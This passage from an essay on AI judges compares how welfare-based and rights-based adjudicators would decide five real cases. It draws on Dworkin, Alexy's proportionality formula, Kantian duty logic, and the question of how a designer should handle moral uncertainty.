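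Grzesiowski's leading example of the problem is American abortion law. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and overturned that ruling in 2022, when the judges were different but the relevant text was the same. This shows that judges' convictions matter, but it is poor evidence that an algorithm would remove their influence. The two courts disagreed about what the constitutional guarantee of liberty protects, and a machine deciding the same case would also have to rely on some answer to that question, which would come from its builders or its training data. Applying the same answer to every litigant would be a gain in equality, but not a reason to think the answer correct.

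Caputo compares Hercules' two tests with two stages in building a language model. Fit resembles pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Justification resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer answers that conform to written principles. Caputo acknowledges that the comparison fails in an important way, because Hercules rejects patterns that express no principle of justice, while pretraining absorbs prejudices along with everything else. Pretraining also favours whatever opinion is most common in the data. Caputo therefore wants designers to add higher-order principles about when minority rights should prevail over majority opinion.

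Others think the project is misconceived. Hannah Arendt Center's *Dworkin's Law & Justice* objects that no judge could master all the law and facts, and that pretending otherwise can hide the interests and power involved. Computers weaken the first objection because they can search every published judgment. The second still holds, because a losing party will find it harder to dispute a ruling that officials present as the one right answer. Cox's point about builders who are unsure what is right also applies to Hercules.

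The New Republic's review similarly criticizes Dworkin himself for paying too little attention to judges' moral mistakes. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), for instance, the Supreme Court invoked liberty to strike down a law limiting working hours. Two equally able judges can both satisfy the test of fit and then choose different principles because their moral views differ. Greater ability would not help a judge whose moral views were mistaken.

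### Proportionality review

Constitutional courts in many countries use a less demanding method called proportionality review. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy divides it into three tests for any measure that restricts a right.

The measure must be suitable, meaning it promotes its aim at least to some extent. In 1980 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a requirement that falconers pass a shooting examination, because shooting has nothing to do with handling falcons. The measure must also be necessary, so it fails if something less restrictive would work as well. In the same year the court rejected a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses that buyers might mistake for chocolate, since a label would have protected buyers equally well. Welfare theorists can accept both results, because each removes a burden that benefited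 nobody.

The third test, proportionality in the narrower sense, covers the cases in which somebody must lose. The more a measure interferes with one right, the more important the competing right or goal must be. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses this as a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, the weight of the restricted right relative to its competitor is

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

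where *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously the competing right or goal would suffer without the measure. *A* is the importance of each side in the abstract, and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions about it. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Reliable assumptions score 1, plausible ones ½, and ones that are merely not evidently false ¼. If *W* is above 1, the restricted right prevails. If it is below 1, the competitor prevails. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the state may act or not.

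Alexy's main example concerns the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it could make the magazine more timid in future. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke that gave many people, including the federal president, mock birth names, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most. With equal abstract weights and reliability, *W* = 4/2 = 2, and the magazine wins. But the court considered "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious. That makes *W* = 4/4 = 1, and the court let the lower court's judgment stand on that point.

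Reliability matters in Alexy's analysis of the German ban on cannabis. The court called the legislature's belief that the ban was needed to protect public health only maintainable, which scores ½. If the threat to health was serious, the denominator of the formula is 4 × ½ = 2. The restriction of liberty was certain, so a moderate restriction gives *W* = 2/2 = 1 and the ban is upheld, while a serious one gives 4/2 = 2 and the ban fails. The court upheld the ban, and Alexy infers that it considered the restriction moderate at most. Because he works backward from the verdict, the example illustrates how the factors combine but doesn't test whether the formula predicts anything. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory describes the court's practice only partly, and is least accurate when the court strikes down a statute.

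### Whether weighing rights is a welfare calculation

Assigning numbers to rights may make them seem like just more entries in a welfare total. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing reduces rights to the level of policies, and so destroys the "fire wall" that protects them. He also thought judges have no rational standards for weighing rights and do it arbitrarily or from habit.

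In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy (2003) replies that weighing consists of judgments that courts support with reasons. The score of 4 for "cripple" stands for the claim that the word seriously violated the officer's rights, and the court defended that claim by explaining why the word was humiliating. Alexy also denies that the fire wall disappears, because rights become disproportionately harder to override as the interference becomes more serious. On a finer scale of nine steps, each worth double the one before, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would score 256 as an interference, against a score of 1 for the reason behind it.

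The first reply is good but does not justify multiplying and dividing the scores. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* points out that such arithmetic requires a ratio scale, on which one value can be exactly twice another, and questions whether constitutional values have one. This doesn't affect the *Titanic* case, where any numbers that put "serious" above "moderate" give the same winner, but it does affect the cannabis case. If light, moderate and serious scored 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the lower half of the formula would be 3 × ½ = 1.5. A moderate restriction would then give *W* = 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and the ban would fall, even though the underlying judgments had not changed. A program would carry out the division regardless, while a human court could treat the numbers as an illustration and ignore them when they mislead.

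Even so, weighing rights can differ from calculating welfare. The scores measure how important an interference is under the constitution, so the officer's humiliation could count as serious even if he had laughed it off, and the readers' enjoyment of the insult need not count at all. Whether the two methods differ in practice depends mainly on how the designer treats large numbers of people. Suppose a million readers would each get a little pleasure from an article that exposes one person's medical records. Alexy's formula contains no term for the number of people, so the designer has to decide whether a million light benefits amount to a serious one. Adding them up would bring back most of utilitarianism. The designer can keep what is distinctive about rights by comparing the claims of individuals and letting no amount of mild pleasure outweigh a grave violation.

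The formula can represent an absolute right by giving it infinite abstract weight. But if two such rights conflict, the program has to divide infinity by infinity, which has no definite value. Alexy is suspicious of absolute rights anyway. The German court recognises a core of private life that the state may not invade, even when the public interest in doing so has greater weight. Alexy (2015) finds this puzzling, because a consideration with greater weight under the constitution ought to take precedence. Nozick would presumably answer that a side constraint determines what a court may weigh, rather than being a heavy weight itself, so a court can consistently refuse to weigh a confession made in someone's bedroom against public safety.

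### Writing duties as logic

Some computer scientists and philosophers have tried to encode duties without weights. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, test "action plans", each made up of an agent's reasons and the act those reasons are supposed to justify. The approach suits code-driven systems because an action plan has the same form as an if-then rule.

Their generalisation principle comes from Kant. An agent must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reasons could act on them while those reasons still held. Take a shoplifter whose reasons are that he wants an item on display (*C*₁) and can get away with stealing it (*C*₂), and whose act is stealing it (*S*). The plan is permissible only if the following is true for the shoplifter, *a*:

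◇ₐ P( ∀*x* (*C*₁(*x*) ∧ *C*₂(*x*) ⇒ₓ *S*(*x*)) ∧ *C*₁(*a*) ∧ *C*₂(*a*) ∧ *S*(*a*) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒ₓ means that person *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. The part beginning with ∀*x* describes a world in which everyone who wants an item and can get away with stealing it does so. The rest adds that the shoplifter's own reasons still apply and that he steals. But shops in that world would install better security, so he could not get away with it, and *C*₂(*a*) would be false. The whole statement therefore fails, and the theft is wrong. The principle determines which statement to test, and evidence about the world, such as a survey of shopkeepers, establishes whether that statement is true. Machine learning can help with the evidence, but popular opinion about theft alone never settles whether theft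 is right.

The sheriff's plan to frame an innocent man fails in a similar way. One of his reasons is that the public will believe the conviction, and people would stop believing convictions if every official did this. But if he adds the reason that nobody will ever find out, the plan may pass. Secrecy weakens the utilitarian defence of the innocent in the same way.

A second principle closes that gap by forbidding agents to adopt a plan that they must believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person gives informed consent. Executing the innocent man is incompatible with nearly everything he intends to do, whether or not anyone finds out. The principle still allows some coercion. If someone steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing a car, a bystander may pull them back, because their plan was to cross only if no car was coming. Kim and colleagues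 also require agents to maximise utility, but only when choosing among plans that have passed the other two tests. Their system therefore follows the same order as the rights-based procedure, considering welfare last.

### When rights conflict

An adjudicator that rejects every ruling that would violate a right may have no ruling left to give. If a newspaper has an absolute right to publish and a patient has an absolute right to privacy, granting an injunction against publication violates the newspaper's right, and refusing it violates the patient's. Nozick's theory avoids many such conflicts because the rights it recognizes mainly require others not to do certain things, so everyone can respect them all at once by doing nothing. A court doesn't have that option, since dismissing the patient's claim is a ruling for the newspaper.

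Dworkin preferred to reply that many conflicts between rights disappear once we understand the rights properly. A steep income tax may not sacrifice liberty to equality, because liberty may never have included a right to keep all one's income. Freedom of the press may never have included a right to publish private medical records that reveal nothing of public importance. This reply is often right, though anyone can use it to define away an inconvenient right. Proportionality review is the better general answer, because the court has to admit that the losing side had a right and explain why that side lost. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* discusses the complaint that such review turns judges into "judge-kings" who overrule parliaments. Stalemates help to answer this complaint, because in a stalemate the legislature's choice stands.

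### Small risks

Nearly everything a court does carries some risk of violating a right. Suppose an adjudicator tries 10,000 innocent people a year and has a 0.1% chance of convicting each one. It will convict about ten of them, and almost certainly at least one. If every risk of convicting an innocent person counts as a violation, the state must close its criminal courts.

The logical tests err in the opposite direction, by permitting too much risk. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian, even though the car close behind may hit his. Braking passes the autonomy test because a crash is not certain. By the same reasoning, braking would pass even if a crash were 99% likely, and drunk driving would pass because the driver might get home without hurting anyone. Their system needs its utility requirement to rule out such plans, so it protects people from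 most risks on grounds of welfare rather than rights.

The best reply is that people have a right only against unreasonable risks. Dworkin argued in 1981 that people are entitled to procedures that give proper weight to the special wrong of convicting an innocent person, though not to the most accurate trial imaginable. An innocent defendant who faces a 0.1% chance of conviction, under rules that also protect him from crime, has a much weaker complaint than the man the sheriff frames. This reasoning applies to each person's risk separately, which is important for a machine whose single rule covers all 10,000 trials. Someone must still choose the highest acceptable risk, and it is hard to see how they could choose it without considering what must be given up to make trials safer. A rights-based theory can limit that kind of reasoning, but I doubt it can avoid it entirely.

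### Disputed lists and general words

Rights theorists disagree about which rights exist. Nozick recognised strong property rights and no right to housing, while Dworkin believed that justice requires a decent minimum of housing, so the tenant's case could depend on which theorist the designer followed. The natural reply is that a court should take its list of rights from the constitution and statutes. The German constitution, for example, abolishes the death penalty, and a judge can apply that provision without a theory of punishment.

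When the enacted list of rights doesn't settle a case, people may still agree on the result. Caputo discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that judges should reason by analogy from concrete cases, because people who reject each other's moral theories can often accept the same ruling. A libertarian and a socialist might both hold that a landlord may not change the locks while a tenant is in hospital. Dworkin objected that analogies need principles to guide them, since abortion resembles infanticide in some ways and an appendectomy in others. Sunstein's method therefore works less well when people disagree deeply, as they often do in the cases that most need a list of rights.

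Even when people agree on a right, it may be too general to decide a case. Caputo makes this point about language models, arguing that telling one to be "just" doesn't let anyone predict what it will do in a new situation. Constitutional AI researchers saw the same difficulty when they tried the general principle of doing what is good for humanity. The model has to interpret that principle, and its interpretation will probably vary with the language and period of its training data.

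Lawyers apply general words to the facts of a case by adding definitions that connect the two. In an example from *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy starts from the rule that murder carries a life sentence. He then adds that treacherous killing is murder, that knowingly exploiting a victim's defenceless condition is treacherous, and that killing a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions exploits such a condition. The life sentence follows logically, but someone has to justify each definition. Courts can build similar chains of definitions for rights, one case at a time.

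Caputo suggests that people choose general principles for an AI and then decide sample cases that the principles leave unclear. Their decisions would guide the model much as precedents guide a court. If people who chose different principles reached the same decision in a case, the designers could rely on that decision without first settling which principle was correct.

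## Five legal cases decided both ways

Five real cases show how much a welfare-based and a rights-based adjudicator would disagree in practice. The rights-based adjudicator follows the strictest version of its theory, which treats rights as side constraints. Some of the figures come from the courts' opinions. The rest are invented for illustration, and one of them changes in each case to show how much the result depends on it.

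### A cement plant and its neighbours

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), seven landowners near Albany sued over dirt, smoke and vibration from a large cement plant. The trial court found that the plant was a nuisance, meaning a wrongful interference with other people's use of their land. It put the permanent damage to all seven properties at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether to stop the plant or let the company keep running it and pay the landowners.

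The welfare-based adjudicator compares how much value each remedy would destroy. Closing the plant would waste less than the full $45 million, because the owner could sell some of the equipment and most of the workers would find other jobs. If closure would cost $20 million altogether, that is about 108 times the damage to the neighbours, so the plant stays open. Making the company pay the neighbours only transfers money, but it gives companies a reason to buy better filters or build somewhere else.

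The rights-based adjudicator asks whether anyone may take the neighbours' right to clean land without their consent. If ownership includes the power to refuse a sale, an award of damages is a forced sale, and the plant must stop. This was already the rule in New York. In an earlier case, a pulp mill worth over a million dollars had polluted a farmer's stream, and the court stopped the mill even though the damage to the farmer was only $100 a year.

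An order to stop would not necessarily close the plant for good. The neighbours could agree to lift it for any price between $185,000 and $20 million, and both sides would gain. The plant might therefore keep running under either theory, but with an order, the neighbours would set the price instead of the court. All seven would have to agree, though, and any one of them could hold out for more.

The welfare-based adjudicator's decision depends on the harm to people who did not sue. Judge Jasen, who dissented, pointed to evidence linking air pollution to lung cancer and emphysema, and thought fine dust especially dangerous. If the plant's dust did $25 million of harm to the wider public's health, the welfare-based adjudicator would close the plant. The rights-based adjudicator would order the plant to stop whatever the harm to the public, because the seven landowners' claim was sufficient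 on its own.

The majority ordered the plant to stop, but only until the company paid permanent damages. It gave up the old rule because closing the plant would cost far more than the nuisance did. But its welfare calculation left out public health, the factor most likely to reverse the decision, because the majority refused to make air pollution policy in a private lawsuit and left that issue to other agencies.

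Jasen accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and argued that the state constitution does not let a private company take property for its own profit. He would have given the company 18 months to solve the problem. The majority answered that the solution depended on research by the whole cement industry, and that a court would find it hard to close one plant if the research failed.

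They also disagreed about incentives. The majority thought the prospect of paying would encourage research, while Jasen thought the company would lose its reason to improve once it had paid. Jasen was right about a plant that has already paid for all its future dust, because it saves nothing by producing less, but the majority was right that owners who have not yet paid still have a payment to avoid. A yearly charge for the damage actually done would have preserved both incentives, but it would have required repeated returns to court.

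### A killing in a lifeboat

In July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Its crew of four escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips, and later caught a small turtle. On the twentieth day, after eight days with no food, Thomas Dudley killed Richard Parker, a seventeen-year-old boy who was helpless from hunger and drinking seawater. Edwin Stephens had agreed to the killing, but the third man, Brooks, had not. All three men ate from the body, and a ship rescued them four days later.

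In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker would probably have died before them. But it also found that if someone had to be killed, there was "no greater necessity" to kill Parker than one of the men.

Suppose that if nobody had been killed, Parker would have had a 5% chance of living until rescue and each of the other three men a 20% chance, and that killing Parker raised the others' chances to 60% each. The expected number of survivors then rises from 0.65 to 1.8. But the court could not change what had happened in the boat, so a welfare-based adjudicator looks at how its ruling would affect later crews.

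Suppose that allowing a defence of necessity would lead to ten more killings in emergencies like this one over the next century, which would save 11.5 lives on balance. It would also lead to five killings by people who exaggerated or invented the danger. The adjudicator allows the defence and acquits. If there would be 20 killings of the second kind instead of five, it refuses the defence and convicts. Counting the lives of the two defendants, who faced hanging, does not change either result.

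The rights-based adjudicator convicts in both versions. Parker had threatened nobody and had not agreed to die, and the number of false claims by other people does not affect his right to live. Saving 30 men instead of three would not change the verdict either, except for a theorist who lets rights be overridden above a threshold of fewer than 30 lives.

Dudley had proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused and nobody asked Parker. Some rights theorists would accept a lottery if everyone had agreed to it. With the figures above, a man who joined one would have raised his chance of survival from 20% to 45%, because he had a three in four chance of being spared and then a 60% chance of living. Parker was the least likely to survive anyway, which makes killing him look especially cruel. But it also means that killing him would lose fewer expected lives than killing someone chosen by lot, so a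 welfare-based adjudicator has less reason to favor a lottery.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge of the England and Wales High Court ruled that the killing was murder. Some of his reasons concern rights and duties. He relied on an older authority, Lord Hale, who wrote that a man under threat of death "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". He also rejected Francis Bacon's view that a drowning man may push another off a plank that can hold only one.

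Coleridge also gave reasons based on consequences. He asked who would judge whether such a killing was necessary and how anyone would compare the value of lives. The person who stood to benefit would decide, and the defence could become a "legal cloak" for terrible crimes.

Lord Coleridge admitted that judges might have given in to the same temptation, but he left mercy to the Crown, which commuted the death sentences to six months in prison. Both theories can approve of convicting the men and then commuting their sentences. A welfare theorist can say that this preserved a clear rule while sparing two men whose execution would have deterred few starving sailors. A rights theorist can say that Dudley and Stephens wronged Parker but were less to blame than ordinary murderers. If an AI adjudicator had applied the rule and no one could grant mercy, the two men would have been hanged.

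### A hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, but only as a last resort. Six frequent flyers challenged the law before it had ever been used.

Suppose there are *a* people on board and *g* people in the target area, and the probability that the attack is real is *p*. Shooting kills *a* people. Holding fire kills *a* + *g* people with probability *p*. If nothing else matters, shooting minimises expected deaths whenever

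*p* > *a* / (*a* + *g*).

With 100 people on board and 500 on the ground, shooting the plane down reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 100/600, or about 17%. If half of suspected attacks are real, the expected deaths are 300 if the state holds fire and 100 if it shoots, so a welfare-based adjudicator upholds the law. If only one in ten is real, the expected deaths from holding fire fall to 60, and the same adjudicator strikes the law down. A rights-based adjudicator strikes it down in both cases, and would even if 99% were real, because the passengers have done nothing that would entitle the state to kill them.

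A threatened attack can be a false alarm. In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a phone call to the United States. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. An association of pilots told the court that people would usually have to guess at hijackers' motives until the end.

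The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the law down. The court said that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as "mere objects" in an operation to save others. It then rejected several arguments for the law:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- Passengers who will soon die anyway have the same dignity as everyone else, and officials can rarely be sure that they will die.
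- Hijacked passengers do not become part of the weapon.
- The state's duty to protect people on the ground extends only to means that the constitution permits.

The result changes if only the attackers are on board. The court held that shooting them down would respect their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for a danger they had created and could end at any moment. The law then passed the court's proportionality test. The presence of one innocent passenger therefore affects the rights-based result more than another thousand people on the ground would.

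The claim that the state would be using the passengers is questionable. Dudley needed Parker's body, whereas the air force has no use for the passengers and would shoot down the plane even if it carried none. A rights theorist who objects only to using people could therefore permit the shooting. The court's conclusion needs a broader principle, that the state may not deliberately kill innocent people even when their deaths are not what saves the others.

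The law would have failed even without the argument from dignity, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose. The court also left open whether people might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state, and whether someone who shot down a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. But it held that the legislature may not authorise such killings in advance, and a program instructed to order them seems clearly to be such an authorisation.

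### A sentence based on a forecast

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He faced up to seventeen and a half years. The trial judge imposed eleven, six in prison and five under supervision. In refusing probation, the judge mentioned a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales.

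Suppose a seventh year in prison would reduce welfare by 10 units, counting the prisoner's loss and the expense, and a serious new offence would reduce it by 40. The welfare-based adjudicator adds the year if the chance that it prevents such an offence is above 10/40, or 25%. It would therefore keep Loomis in prison if 30% of people with his score would commit such an offence during a year of freedom, but release him if only 20% would. The threshold would be higher if prison made people more dangerous afterwards. The American Bar Association has warned of this effect when low-risk offenders are held with high-risk ones.

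Suppose that Loomis's two offences deserved at most six years in prison. The rights-based adjudicator refuses to add a seventh year whether his risk of reoffending is 20%, 30% or 60%, because Loomis would be serving that year for something he had not done and might never do. The adjudicator may still use the forecast to shorten his sentence or decide how closely to supervise him.

The Wisconsin court took a similar position. Judges may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the terms of supervision. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether someone can live safely in the community. These rules are hard to apply together. If two people deserve the same sentence and a judge spares one because of a low score, the other goes to prison because of a high one. A rights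 theorist can reply that neither gets more than they deserve, but the two are still treated unequally.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score. The case is therefore a weak test of how much such scores influence judges, since a judge can't easily know what they would have decided without seeing one. A rights-based adjudicator might be more troubled that the trial judge treated the dismissed charges about the shooting as a serious aggravating factor, although no jury had convicted Loomis of them. State law allowed this, and the judge had warned him before he pleaded guilty.

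The court cautioned that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a record of failing supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to human judges too. A judge who expects a man with twelve arrests to offend again is also relying on experience with other offenders.

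Loomis had a better objection, that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court allowed this because men reoffend more often, so a score that ignored sex would be less accurate, and because Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. A welfare-based adjudicator needs accuracy. A rights theorist can answer that a true statement about men in general does not justify a longer sentence for one man. In 1976 the federal Supreme Court used similar reasoning to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Loomis did not bring that kind of equality claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide one.

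### Evidence from an illegal arrest

In 2004 an investigator in Alabama, Mark Anderson, asked whether there was a warrant for the arrest of Bennie Dean Herring. A clerk in a neighbouring county found one in her database. Anderson arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his truck, a pistol that he could not legally own because of an earlier conviction. Within about 15 minutes the clerk discovered that a court had recalled the warrant five months before, but nobody had updated the database. The arrest was therefore assumed to be illegal, but the drugs and the gun were reliable evidence.

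The welfare-based adjudicator weighs the good and bad effects of a policy. Suppose that excluding evidence after careless record-keeping would free ten guilty people a year, each release reducing welfare by 20 units. Suppose it would also make the police more careful and prevent 30 wrongful arrests, each adding 4 units. The policy would reduce welfare by 200 units and add 120, so the adjudicator lets the jury see the evidence. If the policy prevented 60 wrongful arrests, it would add 240 units, and the adjudicator would exclude the evidence.

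A rights-based adjudicator who believes that the state may not profit from violating someone's rights excludes the evidence in both versions. Another rights-based adjudicator could reasonably admit it and make the county pay Herring damages, because exclusion doesn't undo the arrest and Herring had no right to carry the pistol.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009), five of the nine justices voted to admit the evidence. They said that exclusion is "not an individual right" and applies only where its deterrent effect outweighs the harm of letting guilty people go free. An isolated, careless mistake did not justify exclusion, although reckless record-keeping or deliberately false entries could. This reasoning is the most openly welfare-based in the five cases, and it concerns the enforcement of a constitutional right.

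Justice Ginsburg's dissent gives reasons of both kinds. Excluding the evidence keeps courts from becoming partners in official lawbreaking and puts the government back where it would have been without the illegal arrest. She also thought the majority had misjudged deterrence, because liability for carelessness makes people take more care. The sheriff's department did not routinely check its database, and the court office with the correct records was in the basement of the same building. Damages were not a realistic alternative, since the officer had immunity and the department was not liable for an employee's negligence.

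Ginsburg's point about innocent people is especially important for a system that learns from court records. If the police arrest someone by mistake and find nothing on them, that person will never stand trial, so no court will rule on whether to exclude evidence. Trial records would therefore include the guilty people whom exclusion frees, but hardly any of the innocent people it protects.

Before the Supreme Court required every state to exclude illegally obtained evidence in 1961, 24 states admitted it and 24 excluded it. *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (Atkins and Rubin, 2003) uses an economic analysis to predict more crime after the change, because the police would rely less on searches. This prediction matters for the rule as a whole but has little bearing on Herring's case, because excluding evidence only after database errors would give the police a reason to correct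 the database, not to stop searching.

### Where the results agree and differ

| Case | First welfare result | Changed figure | New welfare result | Rights result | Actual ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement plant | Pay and continue | Public health harm, $0 to $25 million | Close | Stop unless neighbours agree | Pay and continue |
| Lifeboat | Acquit | False claims, 5 to 20 | Convict | Convict | Convicted |
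| Aircraft | Uphold law | Chance attack is real, 50% to 10% | Strike down | Strike down | Struck down |
| Forecast | Add a year | Risk of offence, 30% to 20% | Do not add it | Do not add it | Sentence upheld, but scores may not set its length |
| Illegal arrest | Admit evidence | Wrongful arrests prevented, 30 to 60 | Exclude | Exclude | Admitted |

The two adjudicators would agree on some variations of these cases. Both would shoot down a plane carrying only attackers if that were the only way to save people on the ground. Both could keep a low-risk offender out of prison, and both would probably exclude evidence if the police had planted a false warrant to search someone. In the plane and warrant examples, those who bear the burden (the attackers and the police) are responsible for the problem.

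In other versions, the adjudicators reach the same result for different reasons. With 20 false claims of necessity, both convict Dudley, but the welfare-based adjudicator does so to protect later victims and the rights-based one because of what he did to Parker. If a lifeboat carried a camera and a reliable forecast of when rescue would come, false claims would be easy to expose, and the welfare-based adjudicator might start to acquit while the rights-based one would still convict. Better information about hijackers' intentions would lead them to different rulings in the same way.

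The theories disagree most clearly when one person, or a few, must suffer for the benefit of many others. Parker, the airline passengers and the seven landowners were in this position. The theories also disagree when a court treats someone according to statistics about similar people, as in Loomis's case. Herring's case fits the pattern less well. The right protects a guilty man and does the public some harm, but most of the people who would benefit from more careful police records are innocent strangers.

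A welfare theory that adopts firm rules comes much closer to a rights theory. Suppose officials receive 20 alarms about hijacked planes with 100 people on each, and only one attack is real. Shooting every time kills 2,000 people, while never shooting kills 600. If officials under pressure tend to mistake a 5% risk for a 50% risk, a complete ban saves lives even though shooting would look right to them each time. Similar arguments could support a ban on the defence of necessity, a maximum sentence that no forecast can raise, and automatic exclusion of illegally obtained evidence.

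With those rules, a welfare-based judge would decide four of the five cases the same way as a rights-based one. The cement case is harder, because New York already had a firm rule and its court dropped it when the cost became too high. A welfare theorist could drop the other rules too if forecasts became more accurate.

Theorists within the same family disagree almost as much as those in different families. In Herring's case, the majority and the dissent both weighed deterrence against the harm of excluding evidence and came to opposite conclusions. Some rights theorists would let the cement company pay damages, approve an agreed lottery in the lifeboat, permit the shooting of the aircraft or admit the evidence against Herring. A litigant who knows that a system is rights-based therefore has a better idea of which facts could change its ruling than of what the ruling will be. Under a welfare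 theory, a new study of lung disease could justify closing the cement plant, while a strict theory of property rights would require the company to get the consent of seven property owners.

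## Choosing one theory, combining several, or leaving morality to legislatures

A designer may know how each theory would decide the five cases and still not know which theory is right. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox treats this doubt as the central difficulty of machine judging, because the designer has to build something even while unsure what a judge ought to do. The designer could program the theory that seems most likely to be true, combine several theories, or have the machine apply enacted law and leave moral choices to elected bodies.

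Neither better engineering nor political agreement would remove the doubt. Cox gives an example from a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted and only needed to give a better instruction. However, a designer who had sole charge of eviction cases and a machine that obeyed perfectly could still be unsure whether a tenant's hardship should outweigh the landlord's contract.

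### The claim that people are owed only a better decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Aziz Huq's argument against a general right of this kind. Huq concluded that the usual reasons for wanting a human support a demand for good decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. Builders should correct a biased system, since human judges are biased too and their biases can be very hard to remove. If people want dignity, an impersonal machine may treat them better than a rushed official who airs their failings in public. Machines are also not unique in giving no reasons, since many official acts, such as police stops, come without any stated reasons.

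Huq adds, in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, that people can claim treatment by "a well-calibrated instrument", but not a correct result every time. Appeals to a human can even increase errors. If wealthy parents challenge their children's deservedly low grades and the human reviewers give way, more children end up with the wrong grade.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. This reply is weaker now that language models can discuss moral questions, and Cox thinks they do so about as well as a philosophy undergraduate. Solove and Matsumi also warn that automated decisions rely too much on whatever is easy to quantify, which remains a problem however fluent the machine is.

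Cox objects that the builders may not know which decision is better, a problem that remains however capable machines are. Builders can calibrate a program that reads licence plates by comparing its output with the right answers, but the cement case has no agreed answer. Huq conceded that machines might do worse than humans at fundamental value choices. Cox suspects that Huq conceded this partly because of technical limits that have since eased, and offers normative uncertainty as a stronger reason for the concession.

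### Why not program the most plausible theory?

Cox gives two cases against programming only the theory that seems most likely to be true. They concern jurisprudences, Cox's term for complete theories of what judges ought to do, but the reasoning also applies to theories of welfare and rights.

In one case, the builder is at least 51% confident in a theory that permits either ruling, but on a rival theory only a ruling for the plaintiff is right. A system that contains only the favoured theory may rule for the defendant, which carries a risk of up to 49% of doing wrong, when ruling for the plaintiff carries none. For example, two repayment plans might produce the same total welfare, but one might require the tenant to show her landlord her medical records. A welfare theorist with any doubts about that theory should choose the other plan.

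In the other case, the builder is 90% confident in the favourite theory. On that theory, ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, but on the rival theory, ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. Imagine a refugee who appeals against deportation one day after the deadline. A formalist would dismiss the appeal but consider hearing it only a small breach of the rules. On a rights-based theory, dismissing it would be a grave wrong if the government would then return the refugee to a country that tortures dissidents. Suppose the minor mistake has a severity of 1 and the huge one a severity of 100.

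| Ruling | Cost if formalism is right (90%) | Cost if the rights theory is right (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the appeal | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dismiss it | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Following the favourite theory leads to dismissal, which has about 11 times the expected loss of the alternative. Dismissal would have the lower expected loss only if the rights theory's probability were below 1/101, or about 1%.

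In an earlier article on human judges, Cox (2023) argues that a judge who is fairly sure the law requires dismissal can still be someone who ought to hear the appeal, because "ought" has two meanings. It can refer to what the correct theory of judging requires of a judge, or to what it is rational to do without knowing which theory is correct. These can differ, just as it can be rational to carry an umbrella on a day that turns out dry.

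The same article describes a judge who gives a favourite theory a probability of 45% and two others 30% and 25%. If the favourite supports one ruling and both of the others support the opposite, a judge who follows the favourite issues a ruling that is 55% likely to be wrong. The choice of favourite can also depend on how the builder divides up the theories. A builder who is 55% confident in rights and 45% in welfare favours rights. If the builder splits rights into an absolute version at 25% and a version with exceptions for catastrophes at 30%, welfare becomes the favourite, even though the builder's views have not changed.

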